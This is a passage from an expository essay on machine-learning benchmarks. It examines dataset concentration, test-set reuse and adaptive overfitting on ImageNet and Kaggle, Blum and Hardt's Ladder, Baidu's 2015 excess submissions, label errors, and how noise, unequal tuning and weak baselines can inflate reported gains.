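
### Fewer datasets and fewer ideas

Raji and colleagues compare ImageNet and GLUE, whose creators presented them as measures of progress towards general vision and general language understanding, to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a collection of things you find on a wall, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

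Some critics accept benchmarks for specific jobs, such as transcribing speech, but argue that a finite collection of data can't represent a general ability, and that its makers often chose what was convenient. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database that other researchers had built for other purposes. An analysis of ImageNet's 2011 version traced 45% of the pictures to the United States and about 1% to China.

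Once researchers accept a benchmark as a measure of general ability, they have a reason to work on it whatever their own interests. Raji and colleagues cite computer chess, which in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through possible moves and neglect other problems and methods. However, their position paper offers only historical examples and does not measure how much attention benchmarks have drawn away from other work.

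Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, did try to measure it. They downloaded the records of Papers with Code in June 2021 and examined how 26,691 papers on 133 tasks had used 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets and researchers have used dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, it is

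$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_j x_j}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this coefficient if researchers used them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The differences between all pairs of these counts, counted in both directions, add up to 360, so the coefficient is $\frac{4}{3}\times\frac{360}{800} = 0.60$.

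After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues found that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the four-dataset example, that would be a change from 51, 29, 12 and 8 uses to 60, 25, 10 and 5. The trend is real but moderate, and it was weaker in language research, where even its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

They also found that researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks. Only about 7.5% of the papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. They counted 43,140 uses of datasets by papers, and more than half were of datasets introduced by just twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Google and Microsoft. Church and Kordoni were surprised that some institutions, such as the US National Library of Medicine, were absent, and suspect that Papers with Code covered machine learning better than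 neighbouring fields.

The study is observational, and Koch and colleagues are careful about what it implies. They suspect that popular datasets become more popular because researchers who want recognition choose datasets that reviewers already know. But a shared benchmark works only if many people use it, and some data, such as medical records or recordings from self-driving cars, are available only to a few wealthy organisations. A defender would add that 50 groups with 50 datasets would be in the same position as the handwriting researchers Highleyman described in 1960. Concentration becomes a fault only at some level, and we can't determine that level from the Gini coefficient.

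Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into an "epistemic monoculture", a field with a single approach to producing knowledge. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for five families of methods. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while papers on the other methods continued at about the same rate, so the other methods' share of the fast-growing field shrank.

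If researchers need a record score to publish well and advance their careers, their safest plan is to make a small change to the model that holds the current record. Companies had a similar reason for caution. A scientist at Apple said that improvements from adding data and computing power may get smaller, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

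Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone were not enough to produce a monoculture. DARPA's speech competitions began in 1987, and for the next 25 years benchmarks coexisted with a changing mix of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to slow computers and small datasets, which kept any one family of methods from performing far better than the rest, and to reviewers and theorists who still valued simplicity and economy. Then graphics processors and huge datasets arrived together, and neural networks made far better use of both than other methods did. Because all these changes happened in one field at about the same time, we can't tell from its history how much benchmarks contributed to the narrowing.

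Papers have become narrower in what they emphasise, which may matter more to people outside the field. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded every value used to justify or praise the work. It found 59 values, with performance, generalisation and novelty among the most frequent. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. These figures describe what successful authors chose to write. The study has no comparison group that worked without leaderboards, and papers in pure mathematics seldom mention society either.

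Defenders explain the monoculture more simply, saying that a field looks narrower whenever most people abandon methods that work less well. Koch and Peterson accept that the narrow field was extraordinarily productive, and they think the question of whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than exploratory science can't be answered. François Chollet, a software engineer they interviewed, was more pessimistic. He thought returns had been diminishing for years and that training runs costing billions of dollars might produce models only 20% better. Language models have since improved by far more than that, though partly through new training methods as well as scale.

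## Does reusing a test set cause overfitting? The evidence from ImageNet

Most of the case against SOTA-chasing doesn't depend on the scores being wrong. But by the usual rules of statistics, reusing the same test images for years should also have caused adaptive overfitting and made the scores misleading. ImageNet is the best place to check whether this happened, because researchers used it so heavily and several groups later built new datasets to compare with it.

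ImageNet in effect had two leaderboards. For the yearly competition, the organisers kept the labels of the test pictures private and scored entries on their own server. They also released 50,000 labelled validation pictures, 50 for each of the thousand categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that most papers used these validation pictures as their test set as well as to develop their models. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, which allows the model one guess per picture instead of the competition's five.

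### Why statisticians expected trouble

Suppose a team settles on $k$ models before seeing any test scores and then runs them all on $n$ pictures. Luck pushes some scores too high and others too low, and the more models there are, the further off the worst score is likely to be. A standard inequality limits the damage:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

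Setting the right-hand side to a fixed probability $\delta$ and solving for the error gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$, which grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. Because of the logarithm, testing a hundred times as many models makes the error only slightly larger.

The inequality assumes that nobody used test scores to choose the models. When each model can depend on all the earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is faster because $k$ is no longer inside a logarithm. The table shows the values of both formulas for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These values are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

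| Models tested | Error if chosen in advance | Worst-case error if chosen using earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 45 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact calculation for models chosen in advance. If each model has a true accuracy of 75.6%, a team could test 257,397 of them on 50,000 pictures and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of that figure. For models chosen using earlier scores, the rough formula gives a worst-case error of one percentage point after only five models.

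*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a team can get close to this worst case without learning anything about the task. In a competition with two possible labels and 4,000 hidden answers, a team could submit 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list would score about 50%, give or take 0.8 points by luck. The team could then keep the 500 or so lists that scored at least 50%, which would average about 50.6%. If it then submitted the label chosen by the majority of those lists for each picture, it would score about 61%.

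The team never looked at a picture. Each score gave them a little information about how well one list matched the hidden answers, and the vote combined that information. The winning entry would still score 50% on new pictures. Blum and Hardt checked this in a simulation with 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The combined entry did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

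### The Ladder

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, tries to prevent this mainly by limiting how often teams can submit. Blum and Hardt proposed limiting what a team learns from each submission. Their method, the Ladder, reveals a new entry's score only if it beats the team's previous best by some margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

Suppose the Ladder's margin is half a point and a team's previous best is 80.0%. If its next entry scores 80.3%, the leaderboard doesn't change, and the team can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. If the entry scores 80.7%, it clears the margin, and the team sees 80.5% because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest half point. However many times the team submits, it can see its score rise at most about 200 times between 0 and 100%, so it has much less information for reconstructing the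 answers.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the leading score then grows no faster than about $((\log k)/n)^{1/3}$, no matter how a team exploits the feedback. For $k = 10{,}000$ submissions and $n = 50{,}000$ pictures, this is roughly 6 points instead of 45. They also devised a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the results of the new entry and the previous best differ from picture to picture. A small gain is enough when the two make nearly all the same mistakes. In their simulation, random guessing gained very little against this version, since each success raised the score that the next random list had to beat.

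They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few statistically insignificant swaps among the top ten. So the protection did almost no harm to honest competitors, although this competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

A team with several accounts can get around the Ladder by treating each account as a separate competitor and pooling what it learns. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for the same guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

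### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to the private test server. In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

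The organisers objected that a team with this many submissions can pick whichever of many nearly identical models happens to score best, and can use the test data to decide what to work on next. They said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company not to submit to the server or the competition for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu later dismissed a team leader who, the company said, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

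The extra submissions mattered because the race was close. AIwire (2015) gives Microsoft's error rate that February as 4.94% and Google's as 4.8%. Baidu reported 4.58% in May, after an earlier 5.98%. On the private test set of 100,000 pictures, choosing the luckiest of 200 equally good models with error rates near 5% would lower the reported error by about 0.2 percentage points, or by less if the models made similar mistakes. Such luck could account for much of Baidu's lead over Google, but not for the whole improvement from 5.98%. The organisers didn't estimate how much Baidu gained from the extra submissions.

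### Testing old models on new pictures

The rule Baidu broke applied to the private test server. No such rule covered the public validation images, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning their models on them for most of a decade. To test the effect of this, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr images uploaded at around the same time as the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the larger collection the originals came from, and two graduate students labelled them. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

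Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. If a model had five guesses, the best one fell from 96% to 90% on ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed. These are five of the models they tested on ImageNet, including AlexNet, the winner from 2012:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
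|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Their lead over older models would then shrink on new pictures. In fact PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the ImageNet models, Recht and colleagues found that

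$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}.$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet pictures came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about 1.7 points, even though researchers had probably tuned more on that dataset because it is small and needs little compute.

This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it does not show that the old scores were free of overfitting. Reuse might have inflated every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would leave the slope of the line unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing it would probably require pictures from exactly the same source as the originals, such as a second test set withheld from the start.

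### Why accuracy fell

If overfitting didn't cause the drop, the most likely explanation is that the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues measured each picture's selection frequency, the share of the workers who agreed that it showed the object in its label. A clear photograph of a goldfish might have a frequency of 100%, and a blurred one in a crowded tank 60%. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set. When they chose the pictures with the highest frequencies, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they required a frequency of at least 70%, accuracy was about 3 points lower. The drop of nearly 12 points came from the version meant to match the original frequencies.

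The labels were correct in all three versions, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks developed after AlexNet. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, so the added difficulty may have affected only the models.

The large drop in accuracy on the version with matching frequencies was still odd. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had gone wrong, and they explain why with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These match the rigged coins on the recorded flips, but they'll land heads only half the time from then on.

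Pictures from Flickr are like the fair coins, because they are less clear on average than the pictures that had already passed ImageNet's checks. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers to judge each picture, so some unclear pictures got a high frequency by chance and were matched with ImageNet pictures that really were clear. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 new workers each, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the supposedly matching ones. As their explanation predicted, repeating the matching with judgements from five workers instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14.

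After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5. Those points could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the pictures in the two test sets.

The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. The slope of the line falls from about 1.1 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. A one-point gain on the old pictures therefore came with a gain of about one point on the new ones, and there is no longer clear evidence that the new gain was larger. The margin also includes slopes slightly below one, which would suggest mild overfitting. But the large overfitting that the worst-case formula allows would have produced a much flatter line.

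### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle avoids the problem of matching new pictures to old ones. It usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores as they compete, but their private scores only at the end. If teams overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions. The competitions covered many kinds of data and models, while nearly all the models in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 study were neural networks of one type. The largest competition scored by accuracy, on predicting how people would vote, had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. If one team had sent all those submissions to exploit the scores, the worst-case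 formula would allow an error of about 38 points. In reality, the public and private scores were almost the same, even for the top tenth of submissions.

In most of the other competitions the differences were also small and went in both directions. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but each had an obvious flaw. In one, the test data had not been split randomly. The others had very little independent test data. For example, the public part of one test set had 90 examples, and another competition used brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

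The Kaggle study did find traces of overfitting. The gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. They were typically less than a point, but a point can decide who wins. Because Kaggle limits how often teams submit, the study can't show what would happen with unlimited testing.

### The same ranking on a different dataset

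The rebuilt ImageNet test had the same categories as the original and similar pictures, and the models had all been trained on ImageNet, so their network designs might still suit ImageNet in particular. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a dataset meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its size, with a thousand categories and a thousand pictures in each. They chose arbitrary categories that are not in ImageNet and took the pictures from a huge web collection. Software assigned the labels by comparing each picture's caption with a dictionary definition, and no person checked them.

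They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on this dataset, from AlexNet to much newer networks. Accuracy was about 40% to 60%, far lower than the 57% to 85% on ImageNet, partly because so many labels were wrong. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative improvements over AlexNet were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.99. To avoid adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the rules for tuning in advance and gave every design the same budget.

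Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a very different benchmark could have supported the same progress. They have shown that researchers using ImageNot would have recognised these designs as improvements. They haven't shown that those researchers would have invented the same designs, since ImageNet had already guided the development of most of them. Nine landmark designs are also easier to rank than neighbouring entries on a real leaderboard, which can differ by a fraction of a point. Other researchers found that the ranking of ImageNet models did not fully hold on some smaller and older datasets.

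### Why there was so little overfitting

Mania and colleagues think the main protection against overfitting was the similarity of the models. They examined 66 ImageNet models and measured how often two of them were both right or both wrong about a picture. This happened on 85% of pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if models with these accuracies made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the pictures, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

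When two models agree this often, a test set that happens to contain easy pictures raises both their scores. One model is unlikely to gain many points through luck while the other gains none, so their order is fairly reliable. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets researchers test at least four times as many models chosen in advance before some score is likely to be off by a point. If critics are right that competition leads everyone to try small variations on the same network, that habit has also helped to keep the test set usable.

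Other factors probably contribute. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues found evidence that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, and ImageNet has a thousand. These explanations all depend on researchers trying to build a better model, unlike the team with the 1,000 random lists, which was trying only to raise its score.

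### When the labels are wrong

Even if nobody overfits to a test set, it can become less useful as models improve, because some of its labels are wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and scored models against them. Accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half. Several models matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct prediction.

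Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong vary with how carefully people check. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimates that 6% of the validation labels are wrong, then raises this to nearly 20% after experts reviewed images that the automatic search had not flagged. In the most thorough check so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the images fitted more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand categories.

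Wrong labels don't necessarily change how models rank, as the experiment with ImageNot's noisy labels shows, but they can if they affect some models more than others. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for models trained in the usual way on labelled pictures, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that can also interpret images. On the old labels, a language model could therefore score several points below a conventional model that was no better, so the comparison was fairest between models that had learned from the same data.

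### What a score can reveal

The models in these ImageNet studies learned from a fixed training set that did not include the test pictures, so the test could influence them only through researchers who had seen earlier scores. A test of 50,000 pictures has 50,001 possible scores, so a team learns at most 16 bits of information from each submission. With a thousand possible labels for each picture, the full set of answers contains about 500,000 bits. Even 10,000 submissions would reveal at most a third of that information, and researchers who are trying to improve a model learn far less than the maximum.

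If the training data includes the labelled test pictures, a model can learn from all the answers before anyone has submitted anything. Neither limits on submissions nor the Ladder can prevent this. The similarity between models also offers less protection, because a model that has seen the answers gains points that its rivals don't. Recht and colleagues list the fixed training set as a possible reason they found so little overfitting. Developers of language models gave up that safeguard when they began training on text from the web.

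## Are small gains real? Noise, tuning and weak baselines

Years of reusing ImageNet's test images distorted its ranking of models surprisingly little. But even on a test set that nobody has used before, a method can set a record without being better, because every score depends partly on chance and researchers usually work harder on their own method than on the one they want to beat. Many reported gains are small enough that either chance or this uneven effort could explain them. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, note that the best models on GLUE could differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

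### How much of a score is luck

Take a model that is right about 90% of all the sentences it might ever meet, and test it on 872 of them, the number in the validation set of one GLUE task. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, with a variance of $p(1-p) = 0.09$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

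$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{872}} \approx 0.010,$$

or about one percentage point. The score will land within two standard errors of the truth, between 88% and 92%, about 95% of the time.

Comparing two models on the same sentences is somewhat safer, because only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. Suppose there are 52 such sentences, 6% of an 872-sentence test, and the new model is right on 28 and the old one on 24, a lead of nearly half a point. If the models were equally good, each of these sentences would be a coin toss, and 52 tosses split at least this unevenly about two times in three. The standard error of the gap is roughly $\sqrt{52}/872$, or 0.8 points. At this rate of disagreement, the test would need about 240,000 sentences for a gap of a tenth of a point to equal two standard errors.

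A leaderboard adds to the problem by drawing attention to the highest score. Suppose 20 teams enter models that are all exactly 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. If the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. With a standard error of about one percentage point, the leader will score about 91.9%, although its model is no better than the others.

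| Equally good entries | Expected best, in standard errors above the truth | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 91.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.3% |

Real models make similar mistakes, so the best score is inflated less. If each pair of the 20 models differed on 6% of the sentences, the best score would be about 1.1 points too high instead of 1.9. That is still around ten times the gap at the top of GLUE. None of the teams used an earlier score to design its model, so this inflation isn't adaptive overfitting. A single team can get the same boost by training 20 versions and reporting the best, as can a company that tests many variants in private.

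Training is a second source of luck. A neural network starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. Dodge and colleagues describe a follow-up to BERT that reported the best of 20 or 100 random starts to match BERT's published results. They praise it for also publishing the full range of validation scores, which let readers see how far a typical run fell short of the best.

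### One method gets more attempts

Researchers usually try several combinations of settings, such as how fast a model learns, and keep the best. Each trial is another chance at a high score, so a method that gets more trials has an advantage. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best score after $n$ random trials:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big).$$

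The term in brackets is the probability that the best of the $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. It equals the chance that no trial scores above $v$ minus the chance that all of them score below $v$.

An older method might score 84, 85 or 86 depending on its settings, while a neural network might score 70, 82 or 90, with each outcome equally likely.

| Trials | Older method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
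| 1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 88.9 |

The older method is the safer choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and the network is better after that. The table also implies that a team that renamed the network and tuned it five times could expect it to score eight points higher than the same network tuned once, even though the method had not changed.

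Dodge and colleagues found a real crossover of this kind when they tuned two methods for judging film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, did better on budgets of fewer than ten trials, and a neural network did better on larger ones. They also estimated how much tuning some published results had required. The paper that introduced BiDAF, a widely used question-answering model, did not report its amount of tuning, and they estimated that random search would need about 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor to match its score. In a random sample of 50 papers from the EMNLP conference of 2018, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

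In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later proved that Dodge and colleagues' method of estimating this curve from a limited set of trials is biased, usually downwards, and derived an unbiased version. Readers still need to know how many trials each method had.

### What happened when the old methods got equal treatment

Several groups have rerun published comparisons, giving the old methods the same care as the new ones. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which critics of SOTA-chasing often cite, is one of the most thorough of these studies. It compared three network designs: the LSTM, which dates from 1997, the newer recurrent highway network, and a design previously found by automatic search. A tuning program at Google chose the settings for all three, using about 1,500 trials for a typical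 model. The results below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automatically found design | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved most and went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained so little because its inventors had already tuned it more carefully than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They also retrained their best models from different random starts and found that scores varied by about 0.4 points, so they treat a difference of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's lead over the highway network was well above 1.0. On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters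 and trained for much less time, the LSTM and the highway network scored almost the same. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the newer designs had no real advantage than that the LSTM is always better.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested claimed gains in metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together and is useful for image search. Most papers in the field propose a new loss, the formula that training tries to minimise, and many had reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues gave each of 14 methods the same network, 50 rounds of tuning on validation data and ten final training runs. On pictures of birds, the network trained with the contrastive loss ranked a matching picture first 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best of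 the twelve methods from 2016 or later. The best newer methods beat the contrastive loss on cars (85.5% to 81.8%) and on products for sale (76.2% to 73.1%). There was some progress, but far less than the papers had claimed.

The old losses had looked bad partly because of one 2016 paper. Its implementations used only a small fraction of the image pairs available in each training step, and it set one important parameter to 1 when the best value was around 0.1. Later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of running the old losses again. Some also used a better network for their own loss. One well-known 2017 paper used ResNet50 while its rivals had used GoogleNet, and ResNet50 scored about ten points higher than GoogleNet on cars before any metric learning.

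Research on recommender systems like Netflix's had a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommendation, and could reproduce the results of seven. They compared those seven networks with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item among the top five in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for one of the networks. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did little better than a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

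This comparison may have been slightly unfair to the networks, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods but mostly ran the networks with their published settings. But those settings were meant for the same datasets, so retuning would probably not have helped many of the networks beat the simple methods. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

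In both fields, once a weak result had become the accepted baseline, later authors could beat it honestly without making progress. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 critical surveys and found the same faults in graph learning, search, reinforcement learning and several other areas. In machine translation, researchers could move the standard score by as much as 1.8 points by changing details that papers often left out, while the top two systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart. We can't estimate from the review what share of all published gains are empty, since people mostly survey fields they already suspect. But the review makes the three studies above hard to dismiss as isolated cases.

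### Thirty-question exams

The problem returned in a worse form with language models, because some popular tests of mathematical reasoning are very small. The AIME, an American school competition, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the standard error is 8.4 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each. Because the models choose their words partly at random, their scores on small exams like this one typically varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run. Running the same model on different computers also changed its score by up to 8 points.

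They then retested published training methods, averaging ten runs of each. Some used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on worked solutions from a stronger model. The table shows accuracy before and after training for four of these methods. Each method started from a different model, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

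| Method | Type of training | 2024 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

The large gains reported for Open-RS1 disappeared when results were averaged over enough runs. LIMR's ten-point gain remained after averaging but did not appear on the new exam. Repeating a test measures a model's performance on the same 30 questions more precisely, but it can't show how the model would do on different ones. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved on both exams.

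Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had delivered much less than its advocates claimed. That was a fair summary of these recipes, but not of reinforcement learning in general. Most of the recipes tried to improve small models that had already learned from a much stronger one. When applied to models that hadn't, reinforcement learning often produced clear gains, although ordinary fine-tuning usually produced larger ones.

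### A different winner for different tasks

Combining many tasks into one score gives researchers more test questions, but the ranking then depends on which tasks are chosen. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. This can happen even when every score is accurate. The models were good at different things, so SuperGLUE's creators in effect decided which model would win when they chose the tasks.

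More than 30% of abstracts at many leading conferences claim the state of the art, and readers probably take that claim to mean more than a higher average. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, YongKyung Oh (2026) therefore checks whether the winning method's average lead is more than a fifth of the spread in its lead from task to task, whether the method wins more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it stays ahead when the most favourable fifth of the tasks is removed.

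Suppose model A beats model B by ten points on one task and loses by one point on each of four others. Its average is 1.2 points higher, but it wins only one of the five tasks and would fall behind if the organisers dropped that task.

Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, video, tables of data and forecasting. Just over half of about 1,700 comparisons failed at least one of the three checks. The rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. These figures don't mean that half of all leads are noise, because it is fairly easy to fail one check out of three, and a model that wins by being outstanding at a few tasks may be what some users want. Oh recommends that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and report how many tasks they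 won.

### When small gains add up

Defenders of leaderboards can fairly reply that a gain can be real even if one test can't detect it. Liberman credits progress in speech recognition to a very large number of small improvements. If a test has a standard error of 0.8 points, it can't reliably detect a genuine improvement of 0.3 points, but ten such improvements together are worth three points. Liao and colleagues cite a 2018 example in which minor training tricks raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, by four points. That took it past some newer designs that were supposed to have replaced it.

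Luck alone raises the record much more slowly. In the table of equally good entries, going from 20 entries to 1,000 raises the expected record by only 1.4 points. A much larger rise needs another explanation, such as real progress or unequal tuning.

Researchers can test whether a series of small gains is real by comparing the oldest method directly with the newest. They would give both the same network, data and tuning budget, train each several times, and test them on fresh examples. The newest method should win by close to the sum of the gains if those gains were real and worked together, but the two should be about level if the gains came from noise or weak baselines.

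Metric learning nearly failed this test on birds and did somewhat better on cars and products. In recommender systems, one newer network consistently beat the older one it was meant to improve on, but in most cases one of the simple methods matched or beat both. Language modelling passed the test. In 2014 an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank, and one of the same size, tuned by Melis and colleagues, reached 58.3. Removing either of two techniques that other researchers had published in between worsened its perplexity by five or six points. Small contributions had added up to a large improvement, though the new network designs that were getting the attention had contributed little to it.

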